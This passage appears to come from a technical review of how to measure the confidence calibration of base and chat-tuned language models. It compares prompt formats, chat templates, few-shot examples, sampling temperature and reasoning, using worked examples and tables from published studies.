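Suppose a prompt contains five exam questions, each followed by "Answer:" and a letter, and then a sixth question followed only by "Answer:". A base model needs no instruction to give a letter, because a letter is the obvious continuation. Besides the format, the examples suggest a subject, a level of difficulty and how often each letter is right. Since all five questions have an answer, the model is unlikely to continue with "I don't know". If the examples include confidence figures, the model may imitate those too.

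Instructions have side effects. "Answer with a single letter" mostly sets the format, while "You are a careful expert" also suggests what kind of person is speaking. Kim and Kang found that even a neutral request for a short guess can matter a great deal.

Base models can also make some use of instructions. According to *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), a task description sometimes works nearly as well for them as solved examples, and the two together often work better. An evaluator can therefore give both models the same examples and the same instruction. Nakkiran and colleagues gave every model five examples, but gave explicit formatting instructions only to the chat-tuned models. They found that base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and that many chat-tuned models were overconfident. The formatting instructions probably don't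 explain that difference, but it would have been easy to give them to the base models too.

### Answer uncertainty and format uncertainty

A model can give the right option letter a low probability because it is unsure which option is right (*answer uncertainty*) or because it is likely to begin its reply with something other than a letter, such as "Let's think step by step" (*format uncertainty*). *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) separates these two kinds of uncertainty.

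Let x be the question, y a response and F the format of that response. If every response has exactly one format, then y can only occur when the model uses F, and its probability is a product:

$$p(y\mid x)=\underbrace{p(y\mid x,F)}_{\text{answer}}\;\underbrace{p(F\mid x)}_{\text{format}}$$

The format factor is the total probability of all responses in a given format. For questions with lettered answers, it is roughly the sum of the letters' probabilities.

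Suppose a base model has a 40% chance of replying with a letter, and its most likely letter has a 75% chance when it does. The raw probability of that letter is 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. The other three letters might have probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, with the remaining 0.60 spread over words that could begin a sentence. Normalizing over the letters means dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.40. This gives 0.75, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025, which restores the 75%.

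This choice can decide which model looks better calibrated. Take a chat-tuned model that nearly always replies with a letter, and assume that both models are right 75% of the time:

| | Base model | Chat-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of replying with a letter | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the chosen letter, if the reply is a letter | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Raw confidence | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Distance from accuracy, raw | 0.45 | 0.13 |
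| Distance from accuracy, normalized | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The base model looks much worse calibrated with raw probabilities, but it is perfectly calibrated with normalized ones. Raw probabilities mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how the reply will begin, and only uncertainty about the answer concerns the model's knowledge.

However, the normalized 75% applies only to replies that begin with a letter. In the other 60% of cases, the model might reason first and reach a different answer. The assumption that each response has one format can also fail for a single token, because "A" is both an option and an English article. If the option letters together have only 1% of the probability, much of the probability of "A" may come from sentences that begin with the article. He and colleagues reduce this problem by writing options as "(A)" and ending the prompt with an opening bracket,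 which makes a letter the natural next token. The probability of the bracket, read one step earlier, then estimates the format factor.

### Base models need the examples more

He et al. compared base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to their chat-tuned versions: Llama to Vicuna, and Llama 2 to Llama-2-Chat. They used seven multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU, logic puzzles and detecting toxic comments. Each model answered both with no examples in the prompt and with five. The study measured confidence as the unnormalized probability of the chosen letter.

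Without examples, and with plain letters as options, the base models were underconfident on MMLU. They assigned little total probability to the letters, so even an option far more likely than the others received a low score. With five examples, they assigned more probability to the letters and became well calibrated. The chat-tuned models were overconfident both with and without examples, and on average each had a higher ECE than its base model.

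Much of the base models' improvement came from the format. When the prompt ended with an opening bracket, the difference between using no examples and using five was much smaller. He et al. conclude that examples mainly show a base model which format to use and hardly change its uncertainty about the answer. They assume good calibration within the letter format, and Llama 2 70B fitted that assumption most consistently of all their models. But the bracket only narrowed the difference, so the examples may also have changed the models' uncertainty about the answer.

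On some individual tasks, the base model was so underconfident without examples that the chat-tuned model had the lower ECE. An evaluator who tested the models only without examples would conclude that tuning improves calibration. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the chat-tuned models' apparently good calibration disappeared once the prompt included examples.

The finding that chat-tuned models are overconfident with or without examples also has an exception. When He et al. repeated the MMLU test with the questions laid out as a conversation and gave no examples, the chat-tuned models were *under*confident with plain letters and overconfident with bracketed ones. Five examples improved calibration in both cases, but only to about the level of the plain-text prompt, where the models were still overconfident. So the conversation layout can create format uncertainty in chat-tuned models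 too.

The size of the change also depends on the task. He et al. found the temperature that brings Llama-2-Chat 70B's letter probabilities closest to those of its base model. A temperature of T divides the logarithm of the odds between any two letters by T. The best value was 2.27 for MMLU, so odds of 20 to 1 in the chat-tuned model correspond to about 3.7 to 1 in the base model. It was 1.25 for a set of elementary science questions and 3.62 for toxic comments. A gap measured on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to the gap on another.

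### How much of the gap comes with the chat template

To separate the influence of the template from that of training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested their six pairs of models in three conditions: the base model with plain text, the chat-tuned model with the same plain text, and the chat-tuned model with its template. ECE here covers the token confidence of all four options. The last column is calculated from their results:

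| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template | Share of the rise that came with the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 16% |
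| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 17% |

On average, ECE rises by 0.131 from the base model to the tuned model in plain text, and adding the chat template raises it by another 0.027. About five sixths of the rise therefore comes with post-training, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main source of miscalibration.

The plain-text comparison supports this well, because both models in each pair get the same prompt and ECE rises in all six pairs. The five-sixths figure is less certain, because Gemma 3 4B has by far the largest increase and raises the average share attributed to training. For the two Llama models, about half of the rise appeared when the template was added.

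The base models did well here without any solved examples, which seems to conflict with He and colleagues' results. The format problem must have been small for these newer models, or normalization removed it. With four options per question, 25% of the predictions are right, and ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and 25%. So even if the probabilities weren't normalized, an average ECE of 0.062 means that the four letters together had at least 75% of the probability on average.

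The template condition also changes the wording. The plain prompt opens with "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)", which reads like the heading of an exam with its answer key. The template prompt uses a request instead, "Answer the following multiple-choice question", and moves "Answer:" into the assistant's turn. The extra 0.027 is the combined effect of the template and these other changes, so the template's own effect could be larger or smaller.

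A cleaner test would change only the template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which measured accuracy on 200 mathematics questions and used the same solved example with and without the template. The template lowered accuracy on all six models, usually substantially. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test, a template raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points. The effect of a template evidently depends on the task.

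The result also depends on the confidence score. These are Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' ECE values for P(True):

| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 |

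The chat template lowers ECE in three models and raises it in the other three. For stated percentages, it lowers the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.649 to 0.513 but raises that of the 70B model from 0.214 to 0.414. Post-training, by contrast, raises ECE for every pair on both scores.

Using a chat template can even reverse the measured effect of tuning. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) used the same three conditions on eight model pairs to study how models describe themselves. When prompted about themselves, base models claimed feelings or experiences in 5.5% of outputs, compared with 15% for chat-tuned models in plain text and 1% for chat-tuned models with the template. In plain text, the tuned models therefore made such claims almost three times as often as the base models, but comparing the base models only with the templated ones would suggest that tuning suppresses these claims. Maczan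 didn't measure confidence, but a model that states its confidence as a percentage is also describing itself.

### Why the fourth condition matters

Neither Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues nor Maczan tested the base model *with* the template. Without that condition, the division of the gap depends on the order of the steps. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues change the model first and the format second. Changing the format first could give a very different answer, as these hypothetical values for the missing condition show:

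| Base model's ECE with the template (hypothetical) | Effect of training, plain text | Effect of training, template | Effect of template, base model | Effect of template, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.131 | 0.160 | −0.002 | 0.027 |
| 0.10 | 0.131 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| 0.20 | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.138 | 0.027 |

In the first row, the template has no effect on a base model's calibration and slightly worsens a tuned model's. In the last row, the template alone accounts for 0.138 of the total rise of 0.158, and training adds little. All three rows fit the published results. Training does worsen calibration in plain text, but the size of its effect in the format people use remains unknown.

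Li (2026) fills in all four conditions for a different quantity in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*. Using 5,120 pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, Li measured how much higher the average log-probability per token was for the preferred response. For Qwen2.5-7B, this margin was:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.22 |
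| Chat-tuned model | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The template hardly changed the base model's margin but almost doubled the tuned model's. The effect of training was therefore 0.15 in plain text and 0.47 with the template. In the smaller pairs, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the effect was small in both formats.

However, tuning raised the share of pairs that the models ranked correctly by about the same amount in both formats, 4.4 percentage points in plain text and 4.6 with the template. So the template had a much larger effect on how strongly the 7B model favoured one response than on which response it favoured. A template could likewise have a large effect on a model's ECE and a small one on its AUROC, which depends only on ranking. Li's study doesn't test this because it doesn't measure calibration.

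### The same answer in a different turn

A template also assigns each piece of text to a speaker. For each of the four options on MMLU questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the chat-tuned model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's. The average difference was 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for stated percentages and 0.268 for phrases from "very low" to "very high". Every model showed this difference on every score. It also appeared on mathematics problems, on questions about common misconceptions, and in GPT-5.2 (0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 for the three scores). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". If the scores mainly reflected a tendency to please the user, confidence should have been higher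 for the user's answers.

The choice of turn can reverse the comparison with the base model. These are averages of ECE over the six pairs:

| Score | Base, plain text | Tuned, answer in the assistant's turn | Tuned, answer in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Confidence phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

For confidence phrases, the tuned models are worse calibrated than the base models when the answer is in the assistant's turn. When the answer is in the user's turn, the tuned models are better calibrated in five of the six pairs. Neither placement exactly matches the base model's prompt, which has no turns.

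The cause of this effect is less clear. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say the prompts differ only in where the answer is placed, but the prompts they print for percentages and phrases also differ in wording. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The assistant version also has an extra turn before the request for confidence. Swapping the two wordings would show how much the wording contributes.

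Placing the answer in the user's turn lowers ECE here because the models are overconfident. In an underconfident model, the same drop in confidence would make calibration worse. An evaluator could test whether the bias comes from post-training by running both versions of the prompt on the base model with the chat template. A similar difference there would suggest that the model learned from pretraining text to treat the two speakers differently.

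### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

An evaluator can also make the base model behave more like an assistant, instead of removing the template from the chat-tuned model. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt that contains a few questions with answers in an assistant's style. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B received an average rating of 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the official chat-tuned version. These ratings cover qualities such as helpfulness and do not measure calibration, but they show that a base model can produce usable replies to ordinary requests.

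*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found two weaknesses in base models that matter for measuring confidence: they were much more sensitive to sampling settings than chat-tuned models, and with URIAL they did significantly worse on the second turn of a conversation. Many confidence tests use one turn for the answer and a second for the percentage. A base model might do badly on the second turn simply because its examples contain only one. Requesting the answer and percentage together, or using two-turn examples, would avoid this.

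Writing the examples in an assistant's style also has a drawback. If the examples are fluent and certain, a base model will probably continue in the same tone, so its stated confidence partly reflects the evaluator's writing. URIAL is therefore useful for testing whether a base model *can* express confidence as an assistant would, but it doesn't reliably show how confident the model sounds by default.

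### Confidence figures in the examples

The same problem is sharper with numbers. Percentages in the solved examples can act as anchors that pull the model's own figures towards them.

Suppose a model would state 90% confidence on average without anchors, is right 60% of the time, and moves halfway towards the average confidence in the examples. If the examples average 60%, it states 75%, which is 0.15 too high. If they average 95%, it states 92.5%, which is 0.325 too high. The difference of 0.175 is larger than the gap of 0.165 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found between the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for stated percentages. If the pull is the same for every question, the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same, so AUROC would not change.

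There is little direct evidence on how few-shot examples affect a chat-tuned model's stated confidence. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) used a few-shot prompt to ask a small chat-tuned model to name the dish in a photograph and give its confidence as a percentage. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even when dark images reduced accuracy to 0.22. Ferdous warns that the prompt may be partly responsible for this near-constant value. The study used only one prompt for this model, so it can't separate the effect of the examples from the model's own tendency to give similar confidence values.

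*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that seven models showed anchoring, as people do: their estimates shifted towards numbers in the prompt. Longer reasoning did not reduce the effect. An instruction to restate every number before answering reduced it slightly on all five test items, but the change fell just short of statistical significance. The items did not concern confidence, so the results show only that anchoring could plausibly affect confidence percentages too.

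Spreading the example confidences over the whole scale is a sensible precaution. To test expressions of certainty, Zhou and colleagues built a prompt of about 50 examples, nearly all chosen so that the model's probabilities for the right answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They attached "I'm sure" to an example only when that probability was above 50%. This also tied the expressions to the model's own probabilities rather than to figures the researchers had made up.

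With only five examples, an evaluator can measure how much the percentages in them pull the model's stated confidence by running the test twice, once with low percentages and once with high ones. If the average in the examples rises by 60 points and the model's average rises by 30, the examples have a weight of about one half. This weight may well differ between base and chat-tuned models, so the evaluator should test both with the same examples. The examples should include some wrong answers with low confidence, because otherwise they suggest that every answer is right.

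The request for confidence should also be worded the same way for both models. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared different wordings, including scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 10. Larger models gave more stable answers across these wordings, so a small base model may be especially sensitive to the wording.

### The full two-by-two design

The complete design crosses the model with the format:

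| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | E₁ | E₂ |
| Chat-tuned model | E₃ | E₄ |

Each E is the calibration error in one condition. The effect of training is E₃ − E₁ in plain text and E₄ − E₂ in the template. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, (E₄ − E₂) − (E₃ − E₁). If it is near zero, one number is enough to report the effect of training in both formats. If it is large, the evaluator has to report the two effects separately, because their average would be inaccurate for each format.

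For the four conditions to be comparable, the evaluator should do the following:

- Write the question, instruction and examples once, and use exactly the same text everywhere. In the template conditions this text goes into the user's turn, and the assistant's turn opens with "Answer:".
- Use the chat-tuned model's template for both models. If it adds a system message (standing instructions before the conversation), remove the message or copy its text into the plain prompts.
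- Run every condition with no examples and with five. The first shows how each model responds to the bare request, and the second largely removes the base model's format problem.
- Record the total probability of the option letters, and give ECE for both raw and normalized probabilities.
- Keep a supplied answer in the same turn for both models whenever the template is in use.

The table should report average confidence minus accuracy as well as ECE, because ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a base model is underconfident by 0.05 in plain text and overconfident by 0.05 in the template. Its ECE may be 0.05 both times, so the template would seem to have no effect, even though average confidence minus accuracy rose by 0.10. To estimate the uncertainty in the interaction, the evaluator can resample the questions many times, using the same sample in all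 four conditions, and recompute the interaction each time.

The base model with the template is the hardest condition to interpret, because base models differ in how well they handle the template's markers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the Qwen3-8B base model already used the correct chat template, while Llama 3.1 8B needed extra training of its output layer to follow one. Templates can also change how well a base model performs. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that the choice of prompt template significantly changed the scores of the Qwen2.5-32B base model. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025), Qwen2.5 base models had better overall accuracy on mathematics problems with the chat template than with no template.

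A poor result for Llama in this condition could therefore mean only that the markers are unfamiliar. A good result for Qwen could mean that the "base" model was already trained on conversations in this format, in which case the comparison misses part of the effect of chat data. To help separate these possibilities, the evaluator can add a third format that replaces the special markers with the ordinary words "User:" and "Assistant:", which appear in both models' pretraining text. If the base model is well calibrated with these labels but not with the markers, the markers are the likely problem. If it is poorly calibrated with both, the conversation format itself is the more likely cause.

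## Sampling temperature, repeated samples and reasoning before the answer

A base model and a chat-tuned model can answer the same prompt under different conditions. An evaluator may sample them at different temperatures, draw too few samples to measure how often the answers agree, or let the chat-tuned model reason first while the base model answers immediately. Each of these choices can create or hide a calibration gap, regardless of what the models learned in training.

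### What temperature does to confidence

To choose the next token, a model first computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, and the temperature T controls how far apart those probabilities are:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens, and a higher one evens it out. In a choice between two answers, temperature raises the odds to the power 1/T. If a model favours one answer by 70% to 30%, the odds are 2.33 to 1, and T = 0.5 squares them:

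| Temperature | Odds | Share of samples with the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.53 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 3.35 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 5.44 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 8.32 | 89% |

If the likelier answer is right on 70% of such questions, the model's sampling agreement is perfectly calibrated at T = 1. At T = 0.4, the model gives that answer 89% of the time, but the answer is still right on only 70% of the questions. A base model sampled at T = 0.4 therefore looks just like an overconfident chat-tuned model sampled at T = 1. Using a low temperature for only the base model can hide a real calibration gap, and using one for only the chat-tuned model can create a false gap.

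### Which scores change with the sampling settings

Temperature directly changes how often repeated samples agree, and it also changes the confidence that a model writes out. If a model has a 60% chance of writing "90%" and a 40% chance of writing "70%", its average stated confidence is 82% at T = 1, 84% at T = 0.5 and 90% if it always writes the more likely number.

Token confidence and P(True) don't depend on the sampling temperature if the evaluator computes them from the original logits for a fixed answer. Software may return probabilities computed before or after it divides the logits by the temperature T, so the evaluator should check which.

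The temperature can still change which answer gets a score. In the 70/30 example, the more likely answer is right 70% of the time, but an answer drawn at T = 1 is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Its average token confidence is also 58%, so sampling does not harm calibration. But if one model gives its most likely answer and the other gives a randomly sampled one, their accuracies will differ for a reason unrelated to training.

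*Top-p truncation* keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With option probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first two options and raises the first to 0.78. This happens even at T = 1, so reporting the temperature alone is not enough. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token, so repeated samples are identical, agreement is 100% on every question, and ECE equals the share of wrong answers.

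For scores estimated from samples, the natural setting for both models is T = 1 with no truncation. Results at a product's default settings are also useful, but they reflect those settings as well as the model.

### One temperature for an RLHF model

The best-known evidence that post-training acts like a change of temperature is a short 2022 experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, who tested a model they had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly calibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They linked this result to earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models had scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. Since 1/2.5 = 0.4, the RLHF model behaved roughly like a calibrated model at T = 0.4.

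The earlier example of reward training, with a penalty weight β of 0.3, suggests why one temperature might do so much. For a calibrated model that starts with confidence p in its likelier answer, the training multiplies the odds by exp((2p − 1)/β):

| Share right, and starting confidence | Confidence after reward training | The same at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 61% |
| 80% | 97% | 79% |
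| 95% | 99.7% | 92% |

When p is not far from 50%, reward training multiplies the log odds by a nearly constant factor. A temperature divides the log odds by a constant, so it can roughly undo this. The close match with 2.5 depends on the choice of β, but the pattern doesn't. The temperature correction works less well for the most confident answers, which end up slightly underconfident.

The experiment shows that much of the damage to this model's calibration was a change of scale. Its probabilities still carried usable information about its uncertainty, but they were too extreme. RLHF still did harm, because anyone who uses the model at T = 1 gets the inflated probabilities. The result also doesn't extend to percentages the model might write. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can repair. One temperature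 may also not suit every task, since the best values He and colleagues found for a single model ranged from 1.25 to 3.62.

### Where the evaluator fits the temperature

In *temperature scaling*, the evaluator chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labelled questions, then applies it to the test. This doesn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, because the same option remains the most likely.

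The result depends heavily on the text used for fitting. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four chat-tuned models on multiple-choice questions after fitting a temperature either on general instructions or on questions like those in the test. The ECE values were:

| Model | No correction | Fitted on general instructions | Fitted on similar questions |
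|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A temperature fitted on the wrong kind of text worsened calibration in two of the models, but fitting it on questions similar to the test questions removed between about half and seven eighths of the calibration error. A failed correction is therefore weak evidence that the damage goes beyond the scale of the logits, because the evaluator may have fitted the temperature on the wrong kind of text.

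The same problem affects an earlier result that seems to contradict Kadavath and colleagues. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that a single temperature reduced the ECE of Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270, while their method, which predicts a separate temperature for every token, reduced it to 0.125. But they fitted the single temperature on long written responses, where few tokens carry the answer, and applied it to option letters. They also trained their method with a loss that pushes the model towards uniform probabilities wherever its prediction is wrong. With ordinary cross-entropy, the separate temperatures reduced ECE only to 0.226, so most of the improvement came from the loss.

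### Fitting the tuned model to its base model

Labelled questions are often scarce. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model's probabilities instead of labels. If p is the base model's distribution over the options and q(T) the tuned model's at temperature T, they choose

$$T^{*}=\arg\min_{T>0}\sum_{x\in A}\sum_{i}p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x;T)}$$

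where A contains only the questions on which both models choose the same option. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal.

Including every question in the fit makes the tuned model underconfident. If the base model is right 60% of the time with 60% average confidence, and the tuned model is right 70% of the time, matching the base model's average confidence leaves the tuned model's confidence 10 points too low. Disagreements can also push the temperature up without limit. Suppose a question has two options, and the tuned model gives option A 90% while the base model gives it 40%. No temperature can bring the tuned model's probability for A below 50%, so the best fit for that question is an infinite temperature.

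With disagreements removed, the ECE of Gemma 3 12B, averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU, fell from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature fitted with labels gave 0.097. The method without labels probably did this well because MMLU has few labelled validation questions per subject.

Luo and colleagues also used a temperature to correct Llama 3.1 8B's confidence on medical exam questions at different training stages. Before correction, ECE was 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning alone and 0.251 after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Correction reduced these values to 0.046 and 0.054. On this test, DPO made confidence much more extreme, but the temperature removed nearly all of the calibration error that DPO had added.

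The reference model mainly supplies a reasonable overall level of confidence, so the method does not necessarily recover the probabilities a model had before post-training. Luo and colleagues also fitted GPT-4o to the base version of Gemma 3 12B, an unrelated model, and GPT-4o's ECE on the medical questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

Leaving out disagreements also discards a lot of data. *SupportCal*, by a different team (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), found that base and tuned models disagreed at a median rate of 28.9% on the medical questions and 46.7% on mathematics problems. Adding back about half of these questions improved calibration, but adding all of them made it worse again. The paper's method gives a disagreement more weight when the tuned model's answer is also plausible under the base model and other base models. Across 12 tuned models, average ECE on the medical questions was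 0.319 without correction, 0.067 with agreements only and 0.051 with the weights.

When a base model and its tuned version give different answers, tuning may have done more than raise confidence. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions read from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version. When both models gave the same final answer, these predictions differed little across the layers, and the tuned model was just more confident at the end. When the answers differed, the predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. Adjusting the temperature can undo the inflated confidence, but it can't restore the base model's answer.

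The evaluator should report ECE at T = 1 and again after fitting a separate temperature to each model on the same labelled questions. The gap between the base and chat-tuned models at T = 1 is their difference in calibration without adjustment, and the gap after fitting is the part that rescaling can't remove. Fitting a temperature to only the chat-tuned model would give it an unfair advantage.

### The bias of small samples

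Sampling agreement has a problem even at the right temperature. The most common answer in a small sample tends to look more popular than it is, because the evaluator picks it *after* seeing the sample. If a model is split 50/50 between two answers, ten samples will often come out 6 to 4 or 7 to 3, and the evaluator always reports the larger share. On average, that share is 62%:

| Samples | Average top share, true split 50/50 | Average top share, true split 70/30 |
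|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 75% |
| 10 | 62% | 71% |
| 50 | 56% | 70% |

Small samples also lower accuracy, because the less likely answer sometimes wins the vote. For example, a calibrated model might give two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%. With ten samples and ties broken at random, its reported confidence averages 71%, but the winning answer is right only 66% of the time, so sampling alone makes the model look overconfident by five points.

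The bias is largest when a model spreads its probability widely, so it usually affects a base model more than a chat-tuned one and makes the gap between them look smaller. In the earlier birthday example, which is an extreme case, the true share of any date is about 0.3%, but with ten samples the reported confidence can't be lower than 10%.

Many published values of sampling agreement come from samples this small. Tian and colleagues drew ten per question, and Xiong and colleagues drew five. Drawing more samples reduces the bias. Another solution is to choose the answer using half of the samples and measure how often it appears in the other half. In the 50/50 case, the expected share is then 50%, although a small second half still makes the estimate noisy.

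### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement in free text by drawing 50 samples per question at T = 1 and grouping them by meaning. For most mathematics answers, they extracted the final result and compared the strings. For trivia and other factual questions, they used a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer and judge which answers were equivalent, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence and labelled that group's answer right or wrong.

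Temperature acts on tokens, not on these groups, so lowering it can change which group is largest. Suppose a model gives the right answer in three wordings with a probability of 20% each, and a wrong answer in one wording with a probability of 40%. At T = 1, the right answer has a total probability of 60%. If each wording is a single token, lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 reduces this to 43% and raises the wrong answer to 57%. Greedy decoding always gives the wrong answer. A low temperature can therefore lower accuracy as well as raise confidence.

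Low temperatures are nevertheless common in this kind of work. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) studied three chat-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that confidence in meanings was systematically too high at the standard temperature of 0.5. Fitting a single temperature improved calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones. It also worked better than fitting a separate temperature for each token, which Lamb and colleagues say tends to overfit to filler words.

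A high temperature can lead to more invalid outputs when the model has to write whole replies. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), the Llama 3.2 models and gpt-oss-20b already produced fewer valid outputs at T = 1.5. Rescaling the probabilities of four option letters at T = 2.5 avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

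### Six combinations of model and response style

Nakkiran and colleagues used their measure to separate the effect of training from that of response style. They tested base models and instruction-tuned models, and asked each for a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions brought the total to more than 650 evaluations. They used the reasoning style only for mathematics, where the results were:

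| | Word or phrase | Sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Well calibrated | Well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned model | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on grade-school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

Only the base models that answered without reasoning were reliably well calibrated, on factual questions as well as mathematics. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones. This agrees with the researchers' theory that a model must be able to predict the spread of its own answers before it starts to write.

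Reasoning makes a base model underconfident on grade-school math problems when confidence is measured as the share of samples that give the most common answer. The model's chains of reasoning go wrong in many different ways, but the correct ones all reach the same result. If the right answer gets 60% of the samples on every problem and the errors are scattered over many other numbers, the most common answer is right nearly 100% of the time with a confidence of only 60%. An evaluator who compared this 60% with the accuracy of one random reply, also 60%, would wrongly find perfect calibration, because the confidence is for the most common answer and the accuracy is for a reply that may give a different one.

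These results hold for sampling at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the base models that answered directly would probably have looked overconfident. Those that reasoned first might have looked better calibrated, because the lower temperature would have increased a weak majority among their sampled answers. The study also does not cover the confidence models state in words.

### When the chat-tuned model reasons by default

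Many chat-tuned models now reason before answering unless the user prevents it, whereas a base model prompted with short solved examples answers immediately. Comparing the two this way changes both the training and the response style. On grade-school mathematics, both models are underconfident when they reason, but the base model is well calibrated when it answers directly. Comparing a direct base model with a reasoning chat-tuned model might therefore wrongly suggest that post-training causes underconfidence. On harder problems, the base model is well calibrated when it answers directly and underconfident when it reasons, while the chat-tuned model is overconfident. The same comparison would therefore understate the difference between the two models when both reason.

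Reasoning also changes what token confidence measures. Let r be a chain of reasoning, x the question and a the answer. The model's overall probability for the answer is an average over all the chains it might write:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

For example, 70% of a model's reasoning chains might lead to B and 30% to C, with the model giving a probability of 0.99 to whichever letter the chain reached. An evaluator who reads the letter probability after one chain gets 0.99, but the probability of B averaged over many chains is about 0.70. The model's uncertainty is in which chain it writes, so a single chain doesn't show it. A base model that answers directly might give B a probability of 0.70 and look far better calibrated, although the two models are equally unsure.

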